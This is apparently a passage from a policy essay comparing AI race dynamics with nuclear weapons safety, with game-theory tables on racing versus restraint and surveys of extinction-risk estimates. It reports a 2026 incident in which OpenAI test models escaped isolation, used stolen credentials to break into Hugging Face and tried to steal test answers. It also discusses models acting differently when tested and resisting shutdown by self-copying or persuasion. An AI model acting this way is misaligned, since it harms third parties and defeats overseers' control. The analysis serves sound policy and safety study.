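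This matters for proposals to put advanced AI under government control. In 2024 Bengio suggested non-profit laboratories, or partnerships in which governments oversee the most advanced work and companies sell safe products based on it. That might reduce shareholder pressure. But a government laboratory racing a Chinese one would still have reason to hurry, and it would also be able to hide mistakes more easily. People living near Mayak waited more than 30 years for their government to admit what had happened. By contrast, Benton could explain in public why he left Anthropic just two weeks after leaving.

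## Accidents and loss of human control

The nuclear programmes that polluted Mayak and Hanford took much more care with finished weapons. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, including crashes, fires and lost bombs, and none caused a nuclear explosion. Deterrence needs this reliability because it assumes that weapons do nothing until a leader orders their use, and that the threat of retaliation can frighten that leader. A capable enough AI system might act without an order, and threatening its builder would not stop it.

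### Always and never

American weapons designers call their aim "always/never". A nuclear weapon should always work when the president orders its use, and never work otherwise. The two requirements conflict because a lock that stops a thief can also stop a legitimate crew that has lost contact with headquarters.

The safeguards begin with authentication, or proving that an order is genuine. A military aide follows the president with a briefcase known as the football, and the president has a card of codes, known as the biscuit, to prove his or her identity. The order then goes out in code. Launch crews compare it with codes kept in a safe, and at least two officers must act together.

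Coded locks help prevent people who have a nuclear weapon from using it without orders. In 1960, visiting members of Congress found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft in Europe, guarded by a single American sentry. In 1962, Kennedy ordered electronic locks, called permissive action links, for the American weapons there. A weapon will not arm without the right code, and later versions of the lock shut down after a few wrong attempts. Britain gave more weight to ensuring that its weapons could always be used when ordered. Its missile submarines have no such lock, so a crew could launch without a code from London.

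Other devices guard against accidents. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina, and one of its hydrogen bombs went through most of the steps towards exploding as it fell. A single switch prevented the explosion. In 1968 the Pentagon required that each new weapon's chance of an accidental nuclear explosion be below one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in a fire or crash. If 30,000 weapons just met the first limit, the chance that any of them would explode accidentally in normal conditions during their lifetimes would be about one in 33,000.

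### One person's decision

These safeguards stop everyone except the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* lists reasons to worry about this, including Kennedy's strong painkillers, Nixon's heavy drinking, Trump's flippant threats and the extreme time pressure of a crisis. Gibbons adds that most Americans are uncomfortable with the policy, that members of Congress have proposed limits on a president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and that some other nuclear states require more than one person to decide.

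Gibbons compares a president's authority to order a nuclear strike with that of Sam Altman at OpenAI and Dario Amodei at Anthropic, who can each decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. She explains that the comparison fails in that a president's order kills people directly, within about half an hour, whereas a released model does harm later, when other people misuse it. There may therefore be time to limit the damage, and a company that runs the model on its own computers can also withdraw it.

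A company head is also less free than a president. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, though he returned within five days. Governments can also intervene, as the US government did several times in June 2026. President Trump invited developers to give the government access to new models 30 days before release, but did not require it. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes this as a shift from the freedom companies had enjoyed. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that the government then used export controls to force Anthropic to disable two models for two weeks, because Amazon had found a way around the safeguards on one of them. Later that month, OpenAI agreed to offer its newest model first to customers the administration approved (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its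 most powerful model*).

By placing the danger at the moment of release, the comparison also leaves out the harm a model can do while its developer is still testing it.

### Systems that act without an order

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had reduced their safeguards and put them in what it called a highly isolated environment. The models got onto the internet, used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and tried to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). Observers told Booth that this was the first real case of loss of control, though the immediate harm was limited.

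Nobody at OpenAI had ordered the attack, so a threat of punishment could not have persuaded anyone to call it off. A threat might have led the company to contain the models better beforehand, though liability law can do that too. Once the models were running, a threat would have had no effect on them. An accident like this could also start a conflict. If the models had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing might well have mistaken the intrusion for an American attack.

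*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) points out that nuclear weapons need people to operate them, while a superintelligence could act by itself, and that much of its military value would come from this autonomy. Governments have been reluctant to give up human control over nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that an elected leader who proposed letting AI make launch decisions would soon lose office, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to hand over power. AI companies have the opposite incentive, because customers pay for agents that can work without asking permission.

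Rendall and colleagues explain why such a system might pursue goals that nobody gave it. Developers reward a model for what it does, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training, and the differences may appear only later. Recent models can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result, whereas a warhead behaves the same whether or not engineers are testing it. The coded lock on a warhead only has to stop a thief from using it, but the controls on an AI system may have to work even when the system itself tries to get around them.

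In principle, people could threaten to switch off the AI instead of threatening its builder. A system with goals has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not then achieve them, but that reason could also lead it to resist. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence could copy itself across the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or send its code to a foreign government with a promise of world domination. Before it became that capable, people and the AI might each fear that the other would act first. This is Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, except that nobody knows how to check the AI's intentions.

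### A danger that both sides share

If threats cannot restrain an AI system, governments might still hold back from building it because they fear losing control of it. Both sides would suffer the disaster, as they would in a nuclear war. A simple game-theory model shows when this fear is strong enough to restrain them.

Two equally capable states can each race to superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0.5. In a race, the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, unless the winner loses control, which happens with probability r and gives both states −4. A state that races alone is sure to finish first, so it can expect

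(1 − r) × 1 + r × (−4) = 1 − 5r

This is more than 0.5 whenever r is below 10%. If both race, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 0.5 − 4.5r. A state that holds back while its rival races can expect −4r.

| Risk of losing control (r) | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Trust needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.275 | −0.2 | No amount is enough |
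| 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.4 | 100% |
| 15% | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.175 | −0.6 | 63% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.8 | 44% |
| 50% | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.75 | −2 | 11% |

When r is below 10%, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would gain from mutual restraint. Above 10%, each state does better by matching what it expects its rival to do, whether that is racing or holding back. The last column shows how likely the rival must be to hold back before holding back becomes the better choice. This probability equals (1 − r) ÷ 9r, so it falls quickly as the danger grows.

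Shared danger is therefore a weaker restraint than retaliation. A nuclear power that does not strike first still has its missiles to protect it. In this game, holding back alone gives the worst result in every row. That changes only if a second racer makes the race much more dangerous. Suppose r is 20% when one state races but 30% when two do, because both then cut corners. If its rival is racing, a state gets −0.85 by joining and −0.8 by staying out, so it should stay out.

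Katzke and Futerman call the situation above the threshold a trust dilemma, and argue that people who want a race should accept that the world is in this situation. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, but losing control of a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be disastrous. The system would also probably have to improve very quickly to stay ahead of rivals, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

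In Katzke and Futerman's example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0, though the paper's table reverses those two figures. Given these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, the same level of trust as in the bottom row of the table. They conclude that inspection could make an agreement work even if it were far from perfect.

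That conclusion holds only if the risk is high, which they do not try to show. They write that a "non-negligible" probability of war, loss of control or the collapse of democratic checks at home would make both states prefer restraint. A 5% risk is hardly negligible, yet both states race at that level in the game above. Combining the dangers strengthens their case. A 6% chance of losing control and a separate 5% chance of an equally harmful war give a total risk of about 10.7%, just over the threshold. Even then, each state would hold back only if it were about 93% sure that the other would too.

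Their own worked example shows how a government might knowingly accept the danger. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers Chinese domination as bad as loss of control, so it builds. If a government regards defeat as the end of everything it values, human extinction does not look much worse.

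In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race between two states in which one can be ahead. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of loss of control and ask how bad that loss must be, relative to the value of winning, before each state would pause. In one version of the model, the loser gets nothing and even a small lead is a large advantage. If the two states are level, a mutual pause is stable under their formula once loss of control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. At about 8.9 times, each state would pause even if the other raced.

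If one state has a lead that would win it an even race 88% of the time, it pauses once the ratio reaches about 1.4, whatever its rival does. The follower keeps racing until the ratio reaches about 3.6, because a pause by the leader is its best chance of catching up. Whether shared danger stops the race therefore depends particularly on the state that is behind.

According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, models both prisoner's dilemmas and trust dilemmas. A government's estimate of r largely determines which of the two it thinks it faces.

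### What people believe about the risk

Estimates of the risk differ widely. In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, held before ChatGPT was released, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. Among superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, the median estimate was 0.38%.

In a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, the median estimate for extinction was often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% estimate, which covers permanent loss of control as well as extinction, on this survey and an earlier one. Rendall and colleagues add that 40% of the researchers surveyed in 2023 saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. Knowing how AI works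 does not make these researchers good at forecasting its effects on the world.

Few of these figures can be used directly as r, because r is the risk once somebody races to superintelligence. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% and the chance that anyone builds superintelligence in that time at 50%. If nearly all the danger comes from superintelligence, that forecaster's r is about 20%.

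Some informed sceptics doubt that such numbers mean anything. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread slowly enough for ordinary safeguards to work, and they consider estimates of extinction risk too unreliable to guide policy. The political scientist James Fearon asks how people can usefully define a superintelligence they cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses killed people even when they were hard to conceive of, before modern medicine. This reply is a good reason not to set r at zero, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 1% and 20%.

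The government that is more sceptical of the danger largely decides the outcome. Suppose Washington believes the risk r is 20% and Beijing believes it is 5%. Beijing races whatever Washington does, and Washington, knowing this, does better by racing too. The same thing happens if both privately believe r is 20% but each thinks the other believes it is 5%. To avoid a race, governments therefore have to agree about the danger and know that they agree.

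Roussel and colleagues think such agreement is getting closer, citing public letters, opinion polls, new safety institutes and a 2023 order by President Biden that made developers share test results. But Trump rescinded that order, so official concern can also fall. Ordinary Americans are more worried. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites an October 2025 poll in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday destroy humanity.

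### Hiroshima and the missing agreement

The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 killed tens of thousands of people that day, and photographs, medical reports and survivors' accounts left little doubt about what such a weapon could do to a city. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes the catastrophic risks of nuclear use as "certain and comparatively well-understood" and those of AI as uncertain and changeable.

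The bombing of Hiroshima did not lead countries to agree on what to do about nuclear weapons. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, said in February 1946 that the bomb "made the prospect of future war unendurable" (quoted in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*), but the Baruch Plan still failed. The superpowers did not sign a treaty limiting nuclear tests until 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to war.

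A visible AI accident might still bring beliefs closer together. Before July 2026, some security experts expected governments to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", and Kahn and Forlini asked whether the attack on Hugging Face was that event. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing company Apollo Research, said it should make people take loss of control seriously. But ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reports that some experts saw the incident as part of the trial and error of security work, and that sceptics found the result unsurprising because OpenAI's own staff had turned off safeguards.

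Both reactions can be reasonable. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is hard to control, in which case r is 30%, and an 80% chance that it is easy, in which case r is 2%. The official's overall estimate is 7.6%, low enough to race. If an escape like this one is twice as likely when AI is hard to control, the estimate rises to 11.3%, above the threshold. For a colleague who started with a 5% chance that AI is hard to control, the estimate rises from 3.4% to 4.7%, and it would take three independent incidents of this kind to pass 10%. Someone who thinks the escape shows only that OpenAI built a bad enclosure has no reason to change the estimate.

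People who agree that an accident was serious can still draw opposite lessons from it. When OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, the company had to investigate with a Chinese open-weight model, because American models kept refusing requests that looked like hacking. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that defenders need open models without restrictions. Robert Trager, of Oxford University, thought governments were more likely to restrict such models, and said they would then have to help defend the people who had lost access to them. By 1 September, Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, was expecting a clash over AI regulation at a G20 meeting.

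Accidents have led to narrow agreements. Five months after the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, governments adopted two conventions, one on warning each other of nuclear accidents and one on helping after them. Chernobyl did not lead governments to give up nuclear weapons or, in most countries, nuclear power. A similar duty to report AI accidents seems achievable, and would help a government tell whether an incident was caused by an escaped model or an attack.

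A frightening accident can also make the technology look more valuable. The bombing of Hiroshima, for example, prompted Stalin's crash programme to build an atomic bomb. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that investors take OpenAI's stories about dangerous models as evidence that the models are powerful. Governments may do the same. Suppose an accident raises a government's estimate of r from 8% to 15%, but also convinces it that winning is worth 2 instead of 1. Before the accident, racing alone was worth 0.6, against 0.5 for mutual restraint. Afterwards, racing alone is worth 1.1, so the government has more reason to race.
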